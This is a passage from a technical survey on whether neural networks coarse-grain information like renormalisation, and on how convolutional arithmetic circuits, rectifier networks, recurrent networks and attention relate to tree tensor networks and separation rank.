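Lin and colleagues rejected the mapping between renormalisation and Boltzmann machines. They argued that matching free energies does not make a model match the data, and constructed a family of counterexamples. In a simple case, one visible spin is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its energy H is 0 in both states, so the sum of e^(−H) is 2. Adding a hidden spin gives four joint settings. If each setting has weight 0.9 when the visible spin is +1 and 0.1 when it is −1, the weights still add up to 2 and the free energy is unchanged, but the visible spin is now +1 with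 probability 0.9.

In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta agreed that equal free energies are not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which is stronger. The example above fails this condition because summing e^T over the hidden spin gives 1.8 for one visible state and 0.2 for the other, instead of 1 for both. They acknowledged that an equation in their 2014 paper wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent, and called this a typographical error.

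In the final version of their paper, from 2017, Lin and colleagues accept the clarification but argue that the trace condition is also too weak. Two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially, so it would count one as a renormalisation of the other even if they were unrelated. In a Boltzmann machine, the visible units could reproduce the data perfectly while the hidden units took random values. Renormalisation also requires deciding which features matter, such as a magnet's total magnetisation, and training a machine to reproduce its data does not settle this. Lin and colleagues therefore classify renormalisation as a special case of supervised learning, in which the learner is told what to predict. They make an exception for MERA, because its network structure guarantees that any solution can be read as a renormalisation flow.

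In their reply, Schwab and Mehta successfully defend their algebra against the counterexample. The objection about relevance is more serious, because the mapping would hold even if the hidden units carried no information about the data.

### Keeping what is informative about distant regions

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, supplied the missing definition of relevance. Their rule is to summarise a block of spins so that the summary has as much mutual information as possible with spins far from the block. They exclude a buffer zone around the block because a summary would otherwise also score well for predicting the block's immediate neighbours, which are correlated with the block for purely local reasons.

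Their algorithm uses three Boltzmann machines. Two learn to reproduce data, one estimating the probabilities of the block alone and the other those of the block together with its distant surroundings. The third defines the summary, and training instead adjusts its weights to increase the mutual information.

On the two-dimensional Ising model, with one hidden unit for each 2-by-2 block, the algorithm gave all four spins equal weight, which amounts to Kadanoff's majority vote. Koch-Janusz and Ringel repeated the procedure for up to four rounds, starting from 128-by-128 samples. Samples from below the critical temperature became colder and those from above it became hotter, as renormalisation predicts. From this flow, they located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated the exponent that describes how the range of correlations grows near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact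 value is 1.

A more demanding test used dimers, which cover a grid like dominoes so that every site belongs to exactly one. Theorists know that the right large-scale variables for this system resemble electric fields, not individual dimers, and the algorithm found these variables from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly correlated with each other but with nothing else. The algorithm gave these pairs zero weight because they carry no information about distant regions. Boltzmann machines trained in the standard way learned entirely different filters. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that such machines "do not generally perform RG", contradicting Mehta and Schwab.

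In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues proved that the rule can keep the description from becoming more complicated from round to round. If only neighbouring blocks interact, and each summary keeps all the information its block had about everything beyond its neighbours, then the summaries also interact only with their neighbours. A summary of fixed size can rarely keep all that information, but for a line of Ising spins they found that the unwanted interactions shrink as the summary keeps more of it.

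The choice of rule is still disputed. Bertoni and Renes (2021) argue in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* that the way to minimise long-range interactions is to preserve the information shared between a block and its immediate boundary. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's buffer excludes this information.

### Whether trained machines follow a renormalisation flow

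Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) tested a standard Boltzmann machine directly in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*. They trained it on Ising samples at temperatures from 0 to 6 and tracked the temperature of the configurations along the flow that the machine generated. The temperature moved towards the critical value of 2.27, whereas renormalisation moves it away from that value, as it did in Koch-Janusz and Ringel's experiment.

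*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) compared a single trained layer with a single round of renormalisation, using the correlations between hidden and visible units. Some patterns matched those of renormalisation, but other measurements showed important differences. Together with the dimer result, these experiments are evidence against the idea that training a Boltzmann machine to reproduce its data generally amounts to renormalisation. All of them used small machines and simulated physical systems, so the question remains open for other networks.

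### Why coarse-graining does not imply a tree

Even if every layer of a network did coarse-grain its input, the correlations would not have to form a tree. One reason is that groups can overlap. Suppose each unit in a convolutional layer reads three neighbouring inputs, and successive units start two positions apart. Input 3 then belongs to both group 1–3 and group 3–5, so it can reach the top of the network by two paths, which form a loop. Similarly, Bény's algorithm has loops because a coarse site can influence neighbouring blocks.

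Loops raise the limit on separation rank. In a binary tree with bond dimension 2, the rank between a branch of 1,024 inputs and the other inputs is at most 2. If overlaps add one more link to the cut at each of the ten levels inside the branch, the limit rises to 2^11, or 2,048.

Using non-overlapping blocks does not guarantee a tree with a small bond dimension either. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's blocks did not overlap, and after three rounds a single spin represented an 8-by-8 block. That single spin was enough to find the critical temperature, but not to reproduce the full table of probabilities. Each of the 28 spins on the edge of such a block interacts directly with a spin outside it, and the exact rank between the block and its surroundings is 2^28, about 268 million. Many of the singular values may be small, but even a close approximation needs a bond dimension that grows exponentially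 with the block's side length, as in Vidal's two-dimensional systems.

Renormalisation can summarise each block with a single spin because the new energy function H′ describes how neighbouring summaries interact. A tree has no links between neighbouring summaries, so everything that two blocks share has to pass through their common ancestor. For two-dimensional data such as images, this requires large summaries.

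Renormalisation and classification also treat different things as detail. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule keeps information about distant regions, while a classifier should keep information about the label. Overall brightness is similar in distant regions of a photograph, so their rule would keep it, but it doesn't help tell cats from dogs. In a row of independent coin tosses, no block contains information about the others, so their rule would keep nothing, but a network that computes the parity of the whole row has to keep the parity of every block. Researchers who present evidence that a network discards detail therefore have to specify what that detail is irrelevant to.

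In 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues reviewed this kind of work in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, which proposes applying renormalisation to interpretability. They call the idea that networks coarse-grain information across layers "not new", and do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. In their view, researchers have not yet found a network's natural scale. Candidates include depth, the length of a stretch of text, the noise level in an image generator and the relative strength of different patterns in the activations. It is also unclear what "nearby" should mean inside a network, and a poor definition could produce summaries with tangled long-range interactions.

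Greenspan and colleagues therefore require, in addition to coarse-graining, that once the coarse variables at each scale are known, the remaining detail has only a small, bounded effect on the behaviour of interest. Lin and colleagues' stages have a similar property. Both conditions relate one level to the next, but a tree also requires that separate branches at the same level affect each other only through the summaries above them.

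## The networks that are exactly tree tensor networks, 2015 to 2017

One family of neural networks meets this last requirement by construction. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) introduced convolutional arithmetic circuits and showed that they correspond to a known type of tree tensor network. These circuits resemble ordinary convolutional networks, but they apply no rectifier after the first layer, and they pool values by multiplying them instead of taking their average or maximum. After the first layer they therefore only add and multiply, which are the only operations in tensor contraction.

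### From a circuit to a tree

The input consists of N patches, x1 to xN, which may be single pixels or small squares of an image. The first layer applies the same M functions, f1 to fM, to every patch. These functions may be nonlinear, and their values on a patch are that patch's features.

Each hidden layer then has two steps. A convolution forms weighted sums of the numbers at each position, one sum per channel, without mixing positions. Pooling then multiplies together each channel's values within non-overlapping windows of positions. Windows of two halve the number of positions, so after log2 N hidden layers only one remains, and a weighted sum of its channels gives the score for a class.

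With four inputs there are two hidden layers. At position i, channel α of the first convolution is

u_i(α) = Σ_d a_i(α,d) f_d(x_i)

where the a's are trained weights. Pooling gives u_1(α)u_2(α) for the first pair of inputs and u_3(α)u_4(α) for the second. The second convolution mixes the channels within each pair:

v_12(γ) = Σ_α b_12(γ,α) u_1(α)u_2(α)

v_34(γ) = Σ_α b_34(γ,α) u_3(α)u_4(α)

The last pooling step multiplies these two values, and the output is

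h = Σ_γ c(γ) v_12(γ) v_34(γ)

Every u is a sum over features, so multiplying out the brackets turns h into a sum of products with one feature from each input:

h = Σ A(d1,d2,d3,d4) f_d1(x1) f_d2(x2) f_d3(x3) f_d4(x4)

The sum runs over all choices of d1 to d4. Cohen and colleagues call A the coefficient tensor. Collecting the weights in front of each product gives

A(d1,d2,d3,d4) = Σ_γ c(γ) B_12(γ,d1,d2) B_34(γ,d3,d4)

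B_12(γ,d1,d2) = Σ_α b_12(γ,α) a_1(α,d1) a_2(α,d2)

and B_34 has the same form. One small table therefore describes each pair of inputs, and the only index that the two tables share is γ. With more inputs, further layers join pairs into fours, fours into eights and so on. Numerical mathematicians call this the hierarchical Tucker form, which Hackbusch and Kühn introduced in 2009. It is a tree tensor network with the inputs at the leaves.

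In a small example, each of the four inputs is 0 or 1, and the features are f1(x) = x and f2(x) = 1 − x. For any input, one feature is 1 and the other is 0, so only one term of the sum for h can be nonzero, and A is the table of the function's values. To compute parity, the first channel adds the two features, which always gives 1, and the second computes f2 − f1, which is +1 for an input of 0 and −1 for an input of 1. The second convolution passes both channels on unchanged, so the circuit ends with 1 in the first channel and the product of all four signs in the second. The output is half the first minus half the second. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the signs are −1, +1, −1, −1 and their product is −1, so the output is 1, which is correct for an odd number of 1s.

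Levine and colleagues drew the corresponding tensor network explicitly. Its parts match those of the circuit as follows.

| Convolutional arithmetic circuit | Tree tensor network |
|---|---|
| Number of features per input, M | Dimension of the links at the leaves |
| Number of channels in a layer | Bond dimension of the links at that level |
| Number of positions in a pooling window | Number of branches that meet at a node |
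| Number of hidden layers | Height of the tree |
| Convolution weights | Matrices placed along the links |
| Multiplication within a channel | A tensor that is 1 when all its indices are equal and 0 otherwise |

The last row makes these trees slightly more restricted than general tree tensor networks. Pooling only combines values in the same channel, while a general tree tensor network can also multiply channel 1 of one branch by channel 2 of another. Extra channels remove the restriction. If every link of a binary tree has dimension at most D, a circuit with D² channels per layer can reproduce the network by giving each pair of index values its own channel.

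That construction requires different weights at different positions, which the theory allows. Convolutional networks normally share weights across positions, and a circuit with shared weights is a tree with identical tensors throughout each layer. Swapping the two branches below any node then leaves the output unchanged, because both branches use the same weights and the order of multiplication does not matter. Moving an input to a different branch can still change the output. For example, such a circuit can test whether x1 = x2 and x3 = x4, and exchanging x2 with x3 changes the answer for the input 1, 1, 0, 0.

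Cohen and Shashua proved that if the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the circuit's separation rank across any split equals the rank of the coefficient tensor arranged as a matrix for that split. The leaves stand for patches, which can overlap. If a 5-by-5 patch surrounds every pixel of an image, for example, most pixels appear in 25 patches. The bounds then apply to groups of patches treated as separate variables, and they are much less informative about groups of pixels.

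Researchers have also used these circuits in practice, working with logarithms because multiplying hundreds of numbers quickly produces values too small or too large for a computer to store. In this form, the circuits are SimNets, an image-recognition design that Cohen and Shashua had developed earlier. Cohen and colleagues describe the accuracy of SimNets as state of the art when computing power is limited.

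### What depth adds

Cohen and colleagues compared deep circuits with shallow ones, which have a single hidden layer and one pooling window that covers the whole input. Each channel of a shallow circuit contributes one product, with a separate factor for every input. A tensor's CP (CANDECOMP/PARAFAC) rank is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, so a shallow circuit needs at least that many channels to reproduce the tensor.

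Their main theorem applies to deep circuits with pooling windows of two. Let r be the smaller of M, the number of features, and r0, the number of channels in the first hidden layer. The coefficient tensor then has a CP rank of at least r^(N/2), except on a set of weight settings with measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution fall in that set with probability zero. The theorem holds with or without weight sharing in the deep circuit, and relaxing weight sharing in the shallow circuit does not help it match the deep one.

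The proof splits the inputs into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. A shallow circuit sums one product per channel, and each product has rank at most 1 across this split, so the total rank is at most the number of channels. In a deep circuit, every first-layer window contains one input from each side. The table for one window is an M-by-M matrix, which has rank r for almost all weights. Multiplying the tables of two windows multiplies their ranks, so N/2 windows give a rank of r^(N/2).

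Later layers add several of these products together, and the terms could cancel. But the rank can drop only if certain determinants, which are polynomials in the weights, are all zero. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, so one setting of the weights with full rank establishes the result for almost all settings. For two-valued inputs, one such setting makes the circuit check whether the members of every pair match. With eight inputs, this is the earlier function with rank 16, which agrees with the formula's 2^(8/2).

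With two features and two channels per layer, a deep circuit for 64 inputs has 506 weights if none are shared. For almost every choice of those weights, a shallow circuit needs at least 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, channels to compute the same function. For the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, the deep circuit has 8,186 weights and the shallow one needs at least 2^512 channels, a number with 155 digits. Cohen and colleagues also compared circuits of intermediate depth, and found that the size needed to compute the same function grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers removed.

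However, the exceptions include useful functions such as parity. The parity circuit's output is the difference of two products, so a shallow circuit can compute it with two channels, regardless of the number of inputs. A random change to the deep circuit's weights, however small, almost certainly takes it out of the exceptional set. A shallow circuit then needs exponentially many channels to match the changed function exactly or approximate it arbitrarily closely. But if the change is tiny, the original two channels still give a good approximation. The theorem guarantees that a shallow circuit with too few channels makes some error, but not that the error is large enough to matter.

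The theorem also leaves open whether the functions that depth makes available are useful. In *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that any network of practical size can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, and that a deep network's larger fraction may still contain none that a real task requires. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) shows that the "almost all" part of the result, which holds for arithmetic circuits, fails for networks with rectifiers.

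### How pooling determines the tree

To connect depth with real tasks, Cohen and Shashua asked which parts of the input a deep circuit can relate to each other. They analysed circuits with pooling windows of four, such as 2-by-2 squares of an image. If a split of the inputs divides S of the first-layer windows, the separation rank across that split is at least min(r0, M)^S for almost all weights. If the split keeps each of the last four large blocks whole, the rank cannot exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer.

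On a 32-by-32 image with one pixel per input, a chequerboard split divides all 256 first-layer windows. With two features per pixel, the rank across the split is then at least 2^256, or about 10^77. A circuit with 128 channels in its last hidden layer has a rank of at most 128 between the top and bottom halves of the same image. Square windows therefore favour strong interactions between neighbouring pixels over interactions between distant regions. This suits photographs, in which nearby pixels tend to be closely related.

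Other pooling windows suit other interactions between pixels. For example, take a function on a row of 32 black or white pixels that equals 1 when the row is symmetric (x1 = x32, x2 = x31 and so on) and 0 otherwise. Its rank across the left and right halves is 2^16, so a circuit that pools neighbours in pairs needs 65,536 channels in its last hidden layer to compute it exactly. If the first layer instead pools each pixel with its mirror image, two channels are enough in that layer and one is enough in every later layer.

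Cohen and Shashua tested this idea on artificial 32-by-32 images, each showing a distorted oval blob with holes. One task was to tell whether the blob was nearly solid, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and the other was to tell whether its left and right sides were symmetric. For each property, they labelled the top 40% of images "high" and the bottom 40% "low", and left out the rest. They trained on 20,000 images and tested on 4,000.

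Cohen and Shashua compared two deep circuits with five hidden layers and between 8 and 128 channels per layer. One pooled over 2-by-2 windows, and the other pooled each position with its horizontal, vertical and diagonal reflections. The circuit with square windows was significantly better at judging solidity, and the one with reflections was significantly better at judging symmetry. The paper reports these accuracies only in plots. Networks with rectifiers showed the same pattern with either average or max pooling.

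They state the best accuracies of the shallow networks, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Shallow network | Solidity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit with 4,096 channels | about 62% | about 77% |
| Rectifiers with average pooling | about 58% | about 55% |
| Rectifiers with max pooling | no better than chance | no better than chance |

Cohen and Shashua attribute these poor results to low separation ranks. Another, simpler limitation is that the shallow networks, as defined in the paper, cannot use the positions of pixels, because they share weights across positions and combine all the pixels at once. In the arithmetic circuit, each channel multiplies together one fixed number for each white pixel and another for each black pixel, so its value depends only on how many pixels are white. The same is true with average pooling. With max pooling, each channel has the same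 value for every image that contains both colours, which would explain why the network performed at chance.

The comparison between square and mirror windows is better evidence for the theory. The two deep networks have the same numbers of layers, channels and weights, and differ only in which positions they group. Which network performed better depended on whether its tree matched the task.

### Where to put the wide layers

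Changing the windows changes the shape of the tree. Levine and colleagues kept the shape fixed and varied the widths of its links, which are the numbers of channels in each layer. They treated the coefficient tensor as the state of a quantum system, with one particle for each input patch, so they could apply results about entanglement in tensor networks.

Levine and colleagues applied the minimal-cut bound and also proved a lower bound on the rank, which shows when the rank reaches the minimal cut. If the number of features and all the channel numbers are powers of the same integer, the rank equals the minimal cut for almost all weights. For other widths, they round each number down to a power of an integer p, find the minimal cut of the narrower network, and use the largest result over all p as the lower bound. In their simulations, the rank seldom fell below the original network's minimal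 cut, and then only slightly.

The table compares two example circuits, one wide near the input and the other wide near the output. Both have 16 inputs, windows of two and 16 features per input. Their four hidden layers have r0, r1, r2 and r3 channels, from first to last. Each split assigns alternating stretches of the input to its two sides, so stretches of one separate odd from even inputs, and stretches of eight separate the two halves.

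| Length of each stretch | Minimal cut | Widths 16, 16, 4, 4 | Widths 4, 4, 16, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(r0, M)^8 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 |
| 2 | min(r1, r0, M²)^4 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 4 | min(r2, r1, r0², M⁴)² | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | min(r3, r2, r1², r0⁴, M⁸) | 4 | 16 |

All the widths are powers of 2, so almost every setting of the weights reaches these ranks. Wide early layers give much higher ranks across finely interleaved splits. The circuit with wide late layers has the higher rank between the two halves, because a narrow link near the top limits that rank however wide the early layers are.

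Levine and colleagues turned this into advice for designing networks. If the features that matter are about D inputs long, the layers up to about log2 D should get most of the channels. If a task depends on relations across the whole input, the later layers need to be wide as well. At the time, designers mostly chose widths by experience and trial and error, either keeping the same width throughout or making later layers wider.

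They tested the advice on networks with rectifiers and 2-by-2 max pooling, which the theorems do not cover. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and placed each digit at a random position on a black 64-by-64 background. They shrank the digit to 8 by 8 pixels for the local task and enlarged it to 32 by 32 for the global task.

Both networks had a 3-by-3 convolution with 10 channels, followed by six hidden layers. The "wide-base" network had 4r, 4r, 2r, 2r, r and r channels in those layers, and the "wide-tip" network had the same widths in reverse order. Apart from the first convolution, each had 31r² + 50r weights, or 3,600 when r = 10, so a difference in accuracy could not come from a difference in the number of weights.

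The wide-base network was clearly more accurate on the local task, and the wide-tip network on the global task. The gap narrowed as r increased, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming easy for networks of that size. They too plot the accuracies without giving numbers. Both networks did better on the global task than on the local one, and both did worse than networks usually do on MNIST, where the digits are centred.

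These results support the practical advice more strongly than they support the theory behind it. Three rounds of 2-by-2 pooling reduce an 8-by-8 region to about one position, so the network has to extract most of the information about a small digit in its early layers. A 32-by-32 digit takes five rounds. Narrow layers at the relevant stage would probably hurt performance in any network, whether or not it combines values by multiplication. The experiment shows that width matters most at the scale of the object, but it does not measure separation rank or test whether a network with rectifiers has the ranks of a tree.

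Levine and colleagues also compared the disentanglers in MERA to overlapping windows in convolutional networks. According to *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018), these overlaps reuse information in a way that standard tensor networks do not. A network with overlapping windows therefore no longer matches a tree exactly.

### What a circuit can represent and what it learns

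All these theorems concern which functions a circuit can represent. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) treats this as one of three basic questions about deep learning, along with whether training fits the data and whether the trained network works on new data. Training may never find a function that the circuit can represent. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* raises the same concern, noting that researchers had put far less work into training arithmetic circuits than into training networks with rectifiers.

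Unlike the lower bounds, the upper bounds hold for every setting of the weights. A trained circuit is therefore still a tree tensor network, and no rank can exceed the minimal cut. The designer chose that tree by choosing the pooling windows, so we learn nothing about the data by finding it in a trained circuit.

The lower bounds hold for almost all weights, but training does not pick weights at random. It usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Razin studied tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of shallow arithmetic circuit, and found that gradient descent favours low ranks when the weights start small. Each product in the factorisation grows slowly while small and faster once large, so training tends to learn the products one after another.

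In one experiment, Razin used gradient descent to reconstruct a tensor with four indices and a CP rank of 5 from 2,000 of its entries. The model had 1,000 products, enough to represent any tensor of that size. When the weights started close enough to zero, only five products grew substantially, and the model reconstructed the tensor accurately. Razin also proved a related tendency towards low rank for hierarchical factorisations, which correspond to deep circuits. A trained circuit may therefore have ranks far below the maximum that almost all weight settings reach, and its channel counts alone do not show how much of each link it uses.

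## Where the exact match fails, 2016 to 2020

Convolutional arithmetic circuits match tree tensor networks exactly because they only multiply and add, and use each intermediate result only once. Most networks used in practice break at least one of these conditions. Rectifiers and max pooling replace the multiplication. Overlapping windows, deep recurrent networks, skip connections and attention all use intermediate results more than once.

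### Rectifiers and pooling

In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua kept the non-overlapping windows of the arithmetic circuits and changed only the operation that joins two branches. Where a circuit multiplies two values a and b, a network with rectifiers and max pooling computes

g(a,b) = max(a, b, 0)

With average pooling, g(a, b) is max(a,0) + max(b,0), up to a constant factor. Replacing every multiplication in the circuit's formula with g gives a generalised tensor decomposition, which describes the table of the network's outputs on a fixed set of input patches.

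A diagram of this computation is still a tree, but the number of channels no longer limits the separation rank. Suppose a and b can each be 1, 2 or 3. The table of a·b has rank 1, while the table of max(a,b), with rows (1,2,3), (2,2,3) and (3,3,3), has rank 3. With 100 possible values the rank of the max table would be 100, although each branch sends up only one number. The output of an arithmetic circuit is linear in the channels of any one branch, so r channels allow a rank of at most r. Without that linearity, later layers can respond differently to each value of a channel.

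Average pooling has the opposite problem, since the networks that use it in Cohen and Shashua's analysis cannot represent every function. Only a weighted sum follows their last pooling step, so the output is one function of the first half of the input plus another function of the second half. Its rank across the two halves is therefore at most 2, however many channels the network has. The networks with max pooling can represent every function if they are large enough.

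Depth keeps part of its advantage with max pooling. For 64 inputs with two features and two channels, some weight settings of the deep network give functions that a shallow network needs at least 2^26 channels, or about 67 million, to reproduce. But random weights also have a positive probability of giving a function that a shallow network can reproduce with a single channel. This happens, for example, when the left branch of every window gives values near 1 and the right branch gives values near 0. The maximum then comes from the left branch, even if the weights change slightly. Cohen and Shashua argue, without a full proof, that such cases become rarer as the network gets wider, and the ranks in their simulations rose with the number of channels.

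A low rank in an arithmetic circuit may follow from its design alone. In a network with rectifiers and max pooling, narrow layers do not guarantee a low rank, so finding one would be evidence about the weights that training produced.

### Overlapping windows

Convolutional networks often slide a window of three or five positions along the input one position at a time. Each value then belongs to several windows, so the network must use a copy of it in each. Contraction cannot make these copies because it is linear. If a vector v doubles, the result of contracting it with a fixed tensor also doubles, but two copies of v form the table v_j v_k, whose entries quadruple.

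Inputs with finitely many values are an exception. Each value can be written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a tensor that is 1 when its three indices are equal and 0 otherwise copies such vectors correctly. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* uses this exception to describe networks with overlapping windows. Whenever the network reuses an intermediate result, the tensor network has another branch that recomputes it from a fresh copy of the input, which produces what the paper calls a recursive tree. With five layers and windows of width three, the tree for one output has 3^5 = 243 leaves but only 11 different inputs.

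Copying greatly increases the dependence that a network can represent. Consider an arithmetic circuit with L overlapping layers and windows K positions wide, and a block of inputs that is α wide in d dimensions. The highest entanglement entropy between the block and the rest is at least of the order of

min(α^d, L·K·α^(d−1))

The first term grows with the block's volume and the second with its boundary. Blocks narrower than about LK can therefore follow a volume law, whereas a circuit without overlaps is limited to an area law in two dimensions. For K = 5 and L = 20, the volume law extends to blocks of about 100 by 100. The proof relies on L layers being able to compare inputs roughly LK positions apart. Nearly every input in a small block can be paired with a different input outside it, and each comparison multiplies the rank.

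According to Cohen and colleagues, a network without overlaps would have to be exponentially larger for some functions. However, if a 2-by-2 pooling step follows each convolution, the formula no longer contains the factor L, and the volume law is proven only for blocks about as wide as one window.

MERA also extends the tree structure, but its loops make a single entry of the table hard to calculate. An overlapping network computes an entry in one forward pass.

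### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of R numbers, called its hidden state. A one-layer arithmetic version of this network is a chain of tensors with bond dimension R, so the rank between the first and second halves of the sequence is at most R, however long the sequence is.

A second layer changes this, because the network uses the first layer's state twice, once to update that layer and once as input to the layer above. For N inputs with M features each, *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* gives a lower bound on the highest rank a two-layer network can reach between the two halves of the input. The bound is the number of ways to choose N/2 items from min(R,M) kinds, with repeats allowed. For 100 inputs and R = M = 2, a single layer has a rank of at most 2, and two layers can reach at least 51. For R = M = 10,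 a single layer has a rank of at most 10, and two layers can reach at least about 12.6 billion.

With R and M fixed, the logarithm of this bound grows as the logarithm of the sequence length, the same scaling as in MERA. A stack of recurrent layers can therefore represent much stronger long-range dependence than one would expect from treating its hidden states as the links of a chain.

### When every leaf has the same input

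Copying has its most extreme effect in stacks of bilinear layers, which multiply their inputs in pairs. *Extensions*, a chapter of an online book, notes that the corresponding tensor networks are often called tree tensor networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues showed that a stack of L layers unfolds into a binary tree with 2^L leaves, each of which receives the whole input, because each layer uses two copies of the one below.

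A network with two layers and two numerical inputs, p and q, is enough to show how this affects the limits. Its first layer has one hidden unit, h = (p + q)(p + q), and its output is h·h. The unfolded tree has four leaves, each containing the pair (p, q), and its inner links have bond dimension 1.

If the leaves received four different pairs, the output would be

(p1 + q1)(p2 + q2)(p3 + q3)(p4 + q4)

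This is a single product across every inner link, so its rank there is 1. But all four leaves contain the same pair, and the output is really

(p + q)^4 = p^4 + 4p³q + 6p²q² + 4pq³ + q^4

The five powers of p are linearly independent, as are the five powers of q, so the separation rank between p and q is 5.

The minimal-cut bound still holds, but it is much weaker. No inner link separates p from q, because they occur together in every leaf. A cut between them has to pass through all four leaves, and each leaf contributes a factor of 2, so the bound is 2^4 = 16.

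The output of L such layers is a polynomial of degree 2^L, so the rank between two numbers p and q cannot exceed 2^L + 1, however wide the layers are. A stack with one hidden unit per layer reaches this maximum. For twelve layers the maximum is 4,097, even though every inner link of the tree has dimension 1.

*From probabilistic graphical models to generalized tensor networks for supervised learning* (2018) gives a more general rule for chains of tensors. Multiplying S chains that take the same inputs, each with bond dimension D, gives a single chain with bond dimension D^S. A restricted Boltzmann machine with 100 hidden units is a product of 100 chains of bond dimension 2, so the corresponding single chain has bond dimension 2^100. The paper introduces a "copy operation" for vectors and calls networks that use it generalised tensor networks. *Deep convolutional tensor network* (2020) uses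 the same operation and explains that this is equivalent to supplying several copies of the input.

These networks are still easy to run. Once the input values are fixed, the copies no longer connect the branches, and the remaining contraction is efficient for the designs in the 2018 paper. So being able to evaluate a function through a tree does not show that its inputs depend on each other in a tree-like way.

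The claim about tree structure is informative only if the leaves contain distinct inputs, or if the rank between groups of distinct inputs stays small after all the copies are set equal. In the second case, that rank is the effective bond dimension. One has to measure it on the function itself, because it cannot be read from the widths in the unfolded diagram.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives x + f(x) instead of f(x). At each layer, information can go either through the layer or around it, which gives 2^L routes through L layers. These routes form loops in the diagram.

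Adding affects the rank much less than multiplying copies does, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. In the example with p and q, skip connections add terms such as (p + q) and (p + q)², but the output still has degree 4 and rank at most 5.

Connections between networks with different trees can have a larger effect. Cohen and colleagues studied dilated convolutional networks, the design behind WaveNet, Google's audio generator. Each layer combines positions that are twice as far apart as in the layer before, and changing the order of these gaps changes the tree. They connected the intermediate layers of two such networks with different trees. Even one connection lets the combined network compute functions that neither network could reproduce alone without becoming at least quadratically larger. A network that combines trees in this way may not fit any single tree well.

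### Attention

In the networks above, the wiring determines in advance which values meet. Attention decides this during the computation by comparing tokens with each other. Levine and co-workers analysed its separation rank in a paper that also circulates as *Limits to depth efficiencies of self-attention*. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, simplified each attention head to

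y_i = Σ_j ⟨Q x_i, K x_j⟩ V x_j

Here x_i is the list of numbers for token i, and Q, K and V are matrices of trained weights. The angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results, giving a score for how strongly token i should draw on token j. A full transformer also applies the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the simplified form, routing that depends on the input is multiplication by further copies of the input. The formula contains three x's, so L layers give a polynomial of degree 3^L. Such routing does not by itself require a large rank. Suppose one input, s, is a position from 1 to 8, and the function returns the number stored there. It equals the sum over j of [s = j]·x_j, where the bracket is 1 if s equals j and 0 otherwise. Its rank between s and the eight numbers is at most 8. According to Levine and colleagues,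 the rank of a single simplified attention layer grows only linearly with the number of heads and the width (the length of each token's list). Stacking layers makes the rank grow very rapidly.

The simplified model also leaves out rectifiers and the normalisation of activations. Levine and colleagues defend this by citing an experiment in which Press and co-workers moved all the layers with rectifiers after the attention layers. On a standard text-prediction test, the rearranged model had a perplexity of 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the usual arrangement and 29.2 for the best earlier recurrent network (lower is better). This suggests that the model combines words mainly through attention, but it does not show that removing the nonlinear functions would leave the ranks unchanged.

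They show that in the simplified model, the rank is the same for every split of the positions into two equal groups. For example, splitting the first half of a text from the second half gives the same rank as splitting the odd positions from the even ones. A circuit with pooling windows gives some of these splits a higher rank than others, but attention does not, so this architecture has no preferred tree.

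This symmetry holds when the inputs can be any lists of real numbers. Transformers usually mark each token's position, for example by adding a fixed list of numbers to the token's list. Adding a fixed list to each input doesn't change the ranks over all real inputs. But a vocabulary contains only finitely many lists, and on those the position marks can make some splits much simpler than others. Models such as GPT-2 also break the symmetry by computing each token's output without using later tokens. A trained transformer can therefore still compute a tree-like function of text, but it would have to learn the tree.

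### The depth threshold

Levine and colleagues found that the effect of depth changes when the number of layers L passes log3 d, where d is the width. Below this threshold, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^L, and a shallower network can match a deeper one only with an enormous increase in width. Above it, the logarithm grows roughly as L·d, so adding depth and adding width have similar effects. This is because each layer still triples the number of copies, but the width limits how many different combinations the network can use.

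The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so its threshold is about 6 layers. It has 12 layers and 12 attention heads, and the theorem puts the rank of the simplified model above 10^800 for almost all weights. An exact tree over the tokens would need a link at least that wide between the two halves of the text. This rules out the literal claim for typical weights, though training does not choose weights at random.

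To test the predicted trade-off, the researchers trained ordinary transformers, with all the omitted operations restored, at seven depths from 6 to 48 layers. The models had between one million and 600 million parameters and learned to predict text from Wikipedia, books and web pages. For each depth, they looked for the width at which the next deeper model began to do better with the same number of parameters.

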